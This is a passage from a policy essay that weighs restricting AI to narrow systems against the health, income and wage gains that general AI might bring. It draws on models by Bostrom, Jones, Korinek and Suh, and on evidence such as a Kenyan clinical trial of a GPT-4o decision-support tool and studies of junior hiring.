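Bostrom's calculation concerns health and survival, but advocates of general AI also promise wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) compares how much danger each benefit could justify. In his main model, AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but also brings a single, immediate risk that everyone dies. He values a year of life at six times average annual consumption, in line with American estimates.

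The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but when it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones finds that faster growth justifies a risk of up to 35 per cent when γ is close to 1, but only 4.9 per cent when γ is 2 and 1.9 per cent when it is 3. Even immediate, unlimited consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent.

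He then supposes that AI also halves mortality, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent when γ is 3. The ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life. Lower mortality also offsets the danger directly, because a person loses the same thing whether she dies of cancer or in a catastrophe.

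Most of the increase follows from two of Jones's inputs. He discounts future well-being by 1 per cent a year, on top of the 1 per cent annual chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2 per cent to 1.5, which makes the future a third more valuable and so justifies a risk of about 25 per cent, even if consumption adds nothing. Without the discount, halving mortality would double the value of the future and justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

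By the same arithmetic, halving mortality would benefit some people far more than others. With the 1 per cent discount, someone whose hazard falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent could accept a risk of about 45 per cent. Someone whose hazard falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent could accept less than 5 per cent, although that figure is too low for a real young person, whose hazard will rise with age. Both estimates, like Jones's, assume that mortality falls as soon as AI arrives.

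### When the cures would arrive

The argument for expecting cures soon after general AI is that AI could greatly increase the amount of research. The world has tens of thousands of leading biomedical scientists, and each field has promising problems that nobody has time to study. If AI could do these scientists' work, computers might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them. A cure for cancer that people would otherwise find in 2200 might then arrive within years.

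More researchers would speed up some steps more than others. Scientists designed vaccines against Covid-19 very quickly, but testing took most of a year, and making and distributing the doses took longer. General AI could shorten some of these steps, for instance by planning factories and supply chains. Even if trials and delivery took a decade, a cure in the 2040s would come more than a century early.

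That would be very good for a child, but it might come too late for a woman who already has cancer. The table shows the effect of a five-year delay if treatments reach patients ten years after general AI arrives. It leaves out the risk of catastrophe and assumes that each person's risk of dying stays constant over time.

| Chance of dying per year | Chance of dying during the five-year delay | Chance of living to get the treatment without the delay | The same chance with the delay | Drop caused by the delay |
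|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 4.9% | 90.5% | 86.1% | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 39.3% | 36.8% | 22.3% | 14.5 points |
| 30% | 77.7% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 3.9 points |

With these dates, people with a hazard of about 8 per cent a year lose the most from a delay. They are ill or old enough to be in danger but still have a fair chance of living ten years. The sickest people are the most likely to die during the delay, but they lose less from it, because someone with a 30 per cent hazard would probably have died before the treatment came even without the delay. If treatments would otherwise arrive immediately, the sickest would lose the most, as Bostrom's model implies.

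A delay therefore cannot fairly be blamed for every death that occurs during it. The longer a discovery takes to reach patients, the fewer people now close to death could be saved by hurrying.

These doubts make the expected loss from a delay smaller, but they don't eliminate it. A woman could believe that faster AI is the best hope for her grandparents, who are in their nineties, and still want to slow it down because a catastrophe would be irreversible. She would be accepting a real chance of losing them earlier to reduce the danger to everyone else.

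### Specialist medicine during the delay

Specialist tools would keep improving medicine under a narrow-only policy, so a patient's prospects could be better than they are today. Suppose these tools alone would eventually provide 10 of the 20 extra years in the example. The person with 5 years left would then gain from an immediate launch only if the risk were below 40 per cent, down from 80. For the person with 60 years left, the limit would fall from 25 per cent to 12.5.

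Under the heading "Shifting mortality rates", Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing, perhaps from specialist AI, could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, because they would face less risk of death over those 50 years than they now face in ten. People could plan to wait longer as soon as they foresaw the breakthrough.

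He doubts that such a change will come quickly, because trials and delivery take time. He also warns that AI just short of general intelligence could raise mortality, for example by helping people make new biological weapons or by setting off a major war. In that case the old and the sick would face extra danger while they waited.

His doubt about trials also applies to general AI. In his timing model, mortality drops as soon as a launch succeeds, with no time allowed for trials or delivery. A superintelligence might find ways around those obstacles that specialist tools could not, but a fair comparison should include some delay for both.

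Bostrom also never estimates how likely a breakthrough from specialist medicine is. For his main results, he assumes that mortality stays at its current level until the launch. When he instead assumes that it falls to the level of a healthy young adult before then, the best pauses become longer, though not dramatically so if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent, people facing a high remaining risk would wait much longer. A patient choosing between a narrow-only policy and rapid development would want to know how likely specialist tools are to help her, which no calculation of this kind can yet show.

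### Who is entitled to take the risk?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for counting only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to the distant future. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse. Haggstrom expects readers to take Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, and says that if anyone complains, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

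There is a good reply to part of this. Philosophers often work out what a moral view implies without adopting it, and people who want faster AI frequently appeal to the lives it could save now. Bostrom also states the restriction in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. In the version he posted online, he cautions that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider other important factors.

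But Bostrom is not always so careful. In the paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the online version he calls it "plausible". The weaker word fits the evidence better, because the results depend so much on the assumed death rate, the speed of safety research and the 1,400 years.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live instead of asking what they want. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is only a guess, but people plainly care about things that a count of their own healthy years leaves out, such as whether their children will live and whether humanity will continue.

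Bostrom does consider affection for relatives. An old man may accept a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, but a young woman may want an earlier one for the sake of her parents, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. That answer covers only people who are already alive. Nothing similar offsets concern for later generations, and even a modest amount of that concern changes the result. In one of Bostrom's cases, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life to make humanity's future safer, then in his model they could wait almost eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6.

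Counting future people can favour taking more risk, however, if AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because many later generations would live longer too. But Jones compares using AI with never using it. He acknowledges that waiting may be better if the danger can still fall. Later generations could then have both longer lives and a safer launch.

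Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This would answer the complaint that a few companies are deciding for everyone, but it would do less for the old and the sick. They could all vote to hurry and still lose, because more than half of the world's people are under 35. Bostrom sees a related danger in any long pause. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they will have reason to wait, and their successors may have the same reason to extend the pause when the agreed date comes.

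## Would poor countries lose more than rich ones?

Many people in poor countries die of illnesses that doctors already know how to treat, so cheap access to existing knowledge may matter more to them than new cures. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9. A narrow-only policy would hurt poor countries badly if general assistants were the only practical way to fill such gaps, but much less if specialist tools could do the job or if few people there would use an assistant anyway.

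### Why an assistant might be worth more where experts are scarce

A large hospital can buy one program to read X-rays and another to check prescriptions, and it has staff to look after both, but a rural clinic with one nurse cannot manage a separate product for every need. Each tool requires data from people like the patients it will be used for, someone to maintain it and users who know how it works.

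The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which covers AI in low- and middle-income countries, gives examples of tools that failed in new settings. A program that screened for eye damage caused by diabetes rejected more than 20 per cent of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A British model for triaging suspected Covid-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where patients had a different demographic profile.

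Single-purpose software is especially poorly suited to primary care. In Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis of 9,347 patients from clinics in and near Nairobi, each patient had diagnoses in more than two broad categories on average, such as infections, skin problems and digestive complaints. Older decision software for such clinics follows fixed rules, which can help staff keep to guidelines, but it requires a lot of typing and fits badly into a normal consultation. A general assistant can instead read what the clinician has already written.

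An assistant can also answer in many languages without a new product for each. This advantage varies by language because most training data is in English. The World Bank found that AI answers questions about public services better in English-speaking countries, even after allowing for income. Latam-GPT and SEA-LION, which were built for Latin America and Southeast Asia, can beat the largest global models in some local languages.

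People can use a general-purpose AI system without knowing how to read or owning a smartphone. Ask Viamo Anything lets callers dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear an answer about health, farming, school or work. Records from Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia show that callers have longer conversations and ask about more topics as they gain experience. This suggests that they find the breadth useful, although it doesn't show that the answers improve their lives.

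### How many people would notice if assistants disappeared?

Very few people in the poorest countries use general assistants directly. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use and that 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline.

By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, and 27 per cent in low-income ones. Multiplying these shares suggests that roughly 23 per cent of all people in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, against 0.2 per cent in low-income ones. Use has probably grown since, and the calculation leaves out other chatbots, but neither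 is likely to close a roughly hundredfold gap.

Middle-income countries, which include India, Brazil and Kenya, accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. In World Bank surveys of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms on average used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Version (c) of the policy, which would shut down general assistants, would therefore immediately take away a tool that some shopkeepers in Nairobi or São Paulo already use. A farmer in a low-income country who has no internet connection would mainly lose a service that might have reached him later.

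Counting users also misses people who benefit indirectly. A patient gains if her nurse gets better advice, and a pupil gains if his teacher plans a better lesson, even if neither has ever used a chatbot. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of web searches, because its advice was cheaper and more useful for matching lessons to pupils' abilities.

Even this indirect route depends on basic services. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. In the same region, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. A text-based tutor would help most of those children very little, however capable it was. They lose more from the shortage of electricity, internet access and early teaching than they would from any likely restriction on AI.

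### A general assistant in Kenyan clinics

Better advice could have a large benefit where people do reach a clinic. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already used the health system, which means poor care is killing many patients.

In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to consult. Penda Health, a private clinic network, built a tool called AI Consult into the software where its officers keep their notes. As an officer worked, the tool sent the notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The tool instructed the model to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model's advice appeared automatically, and the officer could accept or ignore it.

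Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult at 16 clinics. They randomly gave it to 52 clinical officers and not to another 51. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from the AI with one patient to the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

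Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. The raw percentages are a poor guide, however, because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more for every 1,000 patients treated.

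Experts compared 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). But the researchers found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, handled malaria drugs, diagnosed high blood pressure or identified malnourished children.

The model cost about $0.04 per patient to run, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. That saving covered the running cost, but not necessarily the cost of setting up the model, training staff and maintaining the records system.

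*AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier quality-improvement study, reported more encouraging results. Across about 40,000 visits in the same clinic network, it found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors with an almost identical tool. The two studies' results are compatible because fewer diagnostic errors don't always lead to fewer treatment failures. A patient can recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and about 98 per cent of patients in the later trial had no treatment failure. A good diagnosis also can't help a patient who never takes the medicine. The trial better shows what patients gained within two weeks, but the earlier study may capture benefits that take longer to appear.

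Officers often did not use good advice from the tool. The experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of these cases, and the experts judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 of them.

Following every suggestion would also be dangerous. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's use in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the officers' final notes. In 118 records, the tool fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes. Officers need enough skill to tell good advice from bad, and inexperienced ones may lack it.

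The same problem occurs among small businesses. The World Bank describes an AI assistant in Kenya that advised owners over WhatsApp on stock, customers and marketing. It benefited only businesses that were already performing well, whose owners were better at choosing and applying the suggestions. If that pattern is common, the more capable people in poor countries would lose the most under version (c), and the poorest would lose less because they had gained less from the assistants.

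The Kenyan trial suggests that patients' immediate loss under version (c) would be modest, at least in clinics like these. Penda already audits its staff and gives them feedback, so a badly run clinic might gain more from an assistant, if it had the computers and connections to run one. Version (b) would let AI Consult keep its current model but not move to a better one. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and nobody has shown how much a newer model would improve patients' health.

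### What specialist tools already do

The World Bank's account supports the idea that poor countries could do well without general AI. The Bank says the gains already visible in public services "largely result from predictive AI algorithms", which forecast an outcome or assign a score.

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in the bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Kenya's courts, for instance, use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog.

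Farming is one of the clearest cases. An Indian farmer who depends on the monsoon has to choose seeds and buy fertiliser before he knows how the season will turn out. In the state of Telangana, AI forecasts let small farmers adjust in advance. Some raised their spending by as much as a third, while others made net savings of up to $560, since farmers have reason to invest more when they expect good rain and less when they expect bad rain. These are the largest effects, and a typical farmer probably gained less.

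Tuberculosis screening shows how a tool can save scarce tests. Cough Against TB, which the non-profit Wadhwani AI built with India's tuberculosis programme, uses the sound of a person's cough to assess whether they need a laboratory test. According to the World Bank, which cites the developer, it correctly flagged nine in ten people. Its value also depends on how many healthy people it flags. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have tuberculosis and the tool catches nine of them. If it also flags 30 per cent of the healthy people, the clinic must run 306 tests to find those nine cases, compared with 108 if it flags 10 per cent.

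In education, a mathematics tutor called Rori sends lessons by text message to basic phones in Ghana. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months made nearly a year's extra progress, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. That is a large gain for roughly 35 hours of practice. However, a year's progress is a smaller step where pupils normally learn little in a year, so the gain may sound larger than it is.

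Specialist tools can also work without an internet connection. Nuru, a phone app that runs offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. A freeze or a ban on general assistants would not affect such an app.

There is little evidence on how any kind of AI affects health. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The test of AI Consult measured whether patients got better, while the figure for Cough Against TB measures accuracy. Cough Against TB, the specialist tool, may look more successful partly because accuracy is an easier test to pass.

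### Small tools that come from large models

The World Bank calls many of these products "small AI", meaning low-cost tools, adapted to local needs, that work on ordinary phones and weak connections. The name can mislead because these tools often depend on large models. Developers typically adapt the small models that run on phones from much larger general ones. With other products, the user sends a text or makes a call, and a large model in a distant data centre produces the answer.

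Adapting a model costs far less than building one. A company in a rich country spends heavily to train a general model and then releases its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A developer elsewhere can download them and train the model further on local examples. The bank lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen among the models available for this. A policy that allows only narrow systems could therefore affect a small tool in Lagos by restricting a large model in California or China.

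| How developers build the tool | Example | Version (b): freeze general systems | Version (c): specialist tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it from the start for one task | A weather-forecasting model | It stays and can improve | It stays, but its programmers lose their AI assistants |
| Adapt a general model to one task | A filter for hate speech on Nigerian Twitter | It stays, but the model beneath it stops improving | It stays only if the rule ignores where the tool came from |
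| Adapt a general model to local languages | SEA-LION | It stays near its present level | It goes |
| Send questions to a general model elsewhere | AI Consult; Ask Viamo Anything | It stays near its present level | It goes |

The second row would be the hardest to handle when drafting version (c). If drafters classified tools by task, the Nigerian filter would be legal, but developers would have no new general models to adapt. Classifying tools by origin would ban a harmless filter because of the model it came from. A sensible compromise would let developers keep adapting existing general models but forbid anyone to offer those models as assistants. This would be hard to enforce because people can already download many of them.

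Under version (b), developers could keep adapting existing models for years. They are far from exhausting what present models can do in African languages, and further training on a modest set of local examples takes little computing power. The freeze would matter more if improving weak performance in those languages required a better general model than if it required only better local data.

Gill's remark is easy to misread here, because a country can benefit from general AI without building it, just as it can use aeroplanes without making them. The World Bank recommends that most developing countries adopt and adapt models from elsewhere, which depends on others continuing to produce them. Its advice is strong evidence that poor countries could manage under a ban on building their own frontier models, but much weaker evidence that they could manage without models built elsewhere.

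### Growth and the value of a little more income

If economic growth is the only measure, rich countries have more to lose. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, if present patterns of work and adoption continue. About two-thirds of the difference arises because firms in advanced economies use AI much more widely. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the bank's study, makes the same comparison in the UN's *World Bank / World Development Report*, but adds that the biggest benefit for developing countries is what AI can do for people's capabilities.

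In the most optimistic scenario the bank reports, AI raises the growth that economies can sustain from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Losing that entire gain would mean 2.4 percentage points less growth a year in advanced economies and 0.8 points less in developing ones. Limiting AI to narrow systems would remove only part of the gain, since specialist tools also raise productivity.

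A smaller percentage loss can still hurt a poor family more than a larger one hurts a rich family. One way to compare the losses is to use Jones's γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose one person consumes ten times as much as another, and the richer person loses 2.4 per cent while the poorer person loses 0.8 per cent. If γ is 1, equal percentages matter equally, so the richer person's loss is three times as bad. If γ is 2, the same percentage matters ten times as much to the poorer person, so the poorer person's loss is more than three times as bad.

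People who agree on the growth figures can therefore still disagree about the answer, because it depends on how much they think money is worth to the poor. The answer also leaves out changes in jobs and wages, which could shift it in either direction.

### Younger populations, shorter lives

Bostrom concludes that the poor have more reason to want superintelligence early because they can usually expect to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap in average remaining years among people now alive is considerably smaller because poor countries have younger populations. But he says people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average.

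He cites demographic studies for this but gives no figures for individual countries. His own shortcut for the world average, life expectancy at birth minus median age, gives the opposite result. A typical rich country today might have a life expectancy of roughly 81 and a median age of 41, and a poor one 63 and 19. The shortcut gives 40 remaining years in the rich country and 44 in the poor one. The second figure is probably too low, because many of the deaths that lower life expectancy in poor countries occur in early childhood, and those who survive it can expect to live beyond 63.

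Bostrom's argument is stronger when he compares people of the same age. A sixty-year-old in a poor country usually has fewer years left than one in a rich country, and is less able to wait. A national average obscures her situation because it also includes millions of children.

Someone in a poor country may have fewer years left to live, but a delay harms her only if the treatment would otherwise reach her. Suppose general AI leads to a treatment that arrives in rich countries after 10 years and in her country after 30, and that she has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year. Without a narrow-only policy, she has a 55 per cent chance of living to receive it. A five-year delay lowers this to 49 per cent. For someone in a rich country with the same risk of dying, the chance would fall from 82 to 74 per cent, so he loses more from the delay but is still far more likely to receive the treatment.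 If governments accepted the delay but got the treatment to her country as quickly as to his, her chance would also be 74 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with no delay and slow delivery.

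## What do workers stand to gain or lose?

Faster growth does not guarantee that workers will earn more. AI can make a worker more valuable by taking over part of her job, or make her unnecessary by taking over all of it. The hope that a narrow-only policy would protect workers depends on specialist tools mostly taking over parts of jobs and general AI mostly taking over whole jobs.

### A job with five tasks

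Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) use their own profession as an example in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists an economist's five main tasks as studying data, doing and publishing research, making forecasts, supervising projects and teaching.

Suppose that each task in a consulting project takes an economist one day, and that "teaching" means training the client's staff. The client pays $1,000 per project, and software can take over a task for $40. The economist then spends the time she saves on the remaining tasks.

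| Tasks the software does | Projects one economist finishes in a week | Most an employer could pay her per week | Economists it takes to finish five projects a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | $1,200 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | $1,533 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | $2,200 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | $4,200 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, if she works without the software | $200 | 0 |

Her work becomes more valuable as long as she is still needed for at least one task. Once software does all five tasks, an employer can get the whole project for $200, so her week's work is worth no more than that.

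The last column shows why economists as a group could suffer much sooner. If lower prices attract enough new clients, all five keep their jobs. If clients still want only five projects a week, four of the economists will be out of work by the time software does four tasks, and competition from them will hold down the fifth's pay.

Wages and employment also depend on which tasks the software takes over. According to earlier work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an occupation may employ fewer people at higher wages when technology replaces the tasks that need little expertise. If it replaces the expert tasks instead, wages may fall because more people can do the remaining work.

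A forecasting tool cannot train a client's staff, but a general system might do both the forecasting and the training, as well as whatever new work the economist moved into next. Korinek and Suh point out that new jobs mostly recombine old mental skills. Writing prompts for chatbots, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A system that already had all those skills could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

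Five specialist tools could replace the economist as completely as one general system could. A narrow-only policy therefore protects her wages only if at least one important part of her job has no tool that can do it. That is plausible for economists, who are few and do varied work. It is much less plausible for taxi drivers, because driving takes up most of their day and a company that automates it can sell to a huge market. Scher and colleagues' proposed freeze exempts self-driving cars, so it would not protect drivers. The policy would probably protect people in varied professional jobs better than people who do mainly one thing, many of whom earn less.

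Version (a), which bans only superintelligence, offers workers the weakest protection, because an AI system only has to be about as good as a worker, and cheaper, to replace her. Version (b), the freeze, would protect her if it stopped general systems before they could do her remaining tasks.

### Wages when AI can do everything

Korinek and Suh extend this reasoning to a whole economy. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. A shortage of any one kind of work holds back total output.

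At first, automation raises wages, because people are scarce and machines make their work go further. Eventually too many workers crowd into too few tasks. People lose their scarcity once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

k / (1 + k)

where k is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, for each unit of labour. If the two are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at 91 per cent. In that second example, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 per cent. Leaving people the last 5 per cent of tasks would not save their wages unless investors had built far more machines in the meantime.

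In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years if machines become able to do every task within five years. If that takes 20 years, wages grow slightly before they collapse. If AI automates many tasks quickly but some can't be automated, wages fall and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made workers scarce again.

They also ask what a government should do to make wages grow as fast as possible in the long run, and find that it should slow automation without stopping it. With the values from their simulations, the ideal pace is to automate 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, wages eventually stagnate at a low level. At zero they would not grow either, because automation is the only source of technical progress in the basic model. These speeds are not forecasts, since the ideal pace would make wages grow by 18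 per cent a year, which no advanced economy has come close to sustaining.

A narrow-only policy might achieve something similar by letting specialist tools automate work gradually. But it would control the type of system rather than the pace of all automation, which the government controls in the model. Specialist tools could still automate work too fast for wages to keep up, or so slowly that wages barely grew. Even under the model's ideal policy, the economy eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

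Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, expects wages to do better. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. AI then takes on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. People may keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, where their labor costs too little to be worth replacing with computers.

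In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn up to the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. He finds that average wages end up higher than before general AI, but that labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing power grows without limit and the workforce does not. For example, if wages start at 60 per cent of national income, and income then rises tenfold while total wages double, workers are better off but their share falls to 12 per cent.

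The two models predict different wages partly because Korinek and Suh assume that, once machines can do a task, one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour. Restrepo allows some work to need a great deal of computing power, which keeps the people who do it valuable. He also describes the long run, so workers could go through a wage slump like Korinek and Suh's before then. Even if the average worker gains, many may lose, since people whose skills take little computing power to copy would earn little. A permanent narrow-only policy would cost the average worker money if Restrepo is right, but it could save most people's livelihoods if Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is the better guide.

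### The missing jobs for young workers

Full automation is still hypothetical, but some young workers may already be losing out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily large language models could do their tasks and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

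Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The losers are therefore mostly people who were never hired, such as a graduate whose applications fail and who cannot tell whether AI contributed.

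Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose job market may have weakened for other reasons. In their regressions, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 points after they allowed for education. The ADP payroll data may also overstate the gap. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, it was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data for a similar period.

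In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work is a better explanation. New staff need supervision and learn by working beside experienced colleagues, which is harder when everyone is at home. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, researchers examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered each factor alone, much higher exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

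The timing of the fall in junior hiring supports those who doubt that AI caused it. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB also cites an analysis by the New York Fed, part of the American central bank, which found that AI did not explain rising unemployment among young graduates.

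But Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the same measure of remote work and found that their 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of junior hires. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and the seniority of each role.

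AI could also have become a cause later, even though the fall in hiring started early. The gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after hiring first fell. Remote work and AI may both have contributed, but nobody has established how much of the gap is due to each.

Broader studies suggest AI has had a smaller effect on jobs. EPI's *Class of 2026*, from a worker-focused American think tank, notes that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. National studies from Denmark and the United States, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no clear link between AI and total employment. But the same report describes concentrated losses among freelance writers, whose monthly earnings on one online platform were 5.2 per cent lower four months after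 ChatGPT's release.

None of these studies tests a narrow-only policy, because none compares workers exposed only to specialist tools with workers also exposed to general assistants. If assistants did reduce junior hiring, version (c) might bring some jobs back, but employers could still buy specialist software for bookkeeping or customer service and hire fewer beginners.

### Helping workers or limiting generality?

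How people use AI may affect jobs more than how general it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, a general assistant, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second.

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage the second kind of use. In *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), they define pro-worker technology as technology that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable". In a longer paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they say AI could extend people's judgement, help them learn faster and give them new tasks. They expect too little AI of this kind without government action, partly because companies have the wrong incentives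 and partly because the industry is too attached to automation. Their proposals include public investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise.

Keeping AI narrow is a different aim from building AI that assists workers rather than replacing them. A strict limit on generality would stop AI Consult, which advises Kenyan clinical officers, but allow self-driving taxis, which replace drivers.

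In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans says he too wants technology to spread income and wealth more equally, but still does not know what pro-worker AI is after reading the paper about it. His complaint is fair, because one tool can help some workers at the expense of others. If an AI assistant lets a new bookkeeper do work that an accountant spent years learning, the bookkeeper's skills become more valuable and the accountant's less.

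*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that technology's effects depend on millions of business decisions that officials cannot plan. This is a good argument against asking officials to choose which tools to support, but a weaker one against tax reform. Taxing wages and machines alike, for instance, would give employers less reason to automate just to save tax, and would not require officials to predict which tools help workers. An AI system's generality may be easier to regulate than its helpfulness to workers, but limiting generality is a poor way to protect wages if narrow tools can also replace people.

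Workers can also bargain with employers over the use of AI. A union contract could require an employer to consult workers before introducing any new AI system, narrow or general, or guarantee jobs for some years afterwards. Bus drivers would gain much more from such a contract than from a limit on general AI, because a narrow system is enough to threaten their jobs.

### Workers as customers and savers

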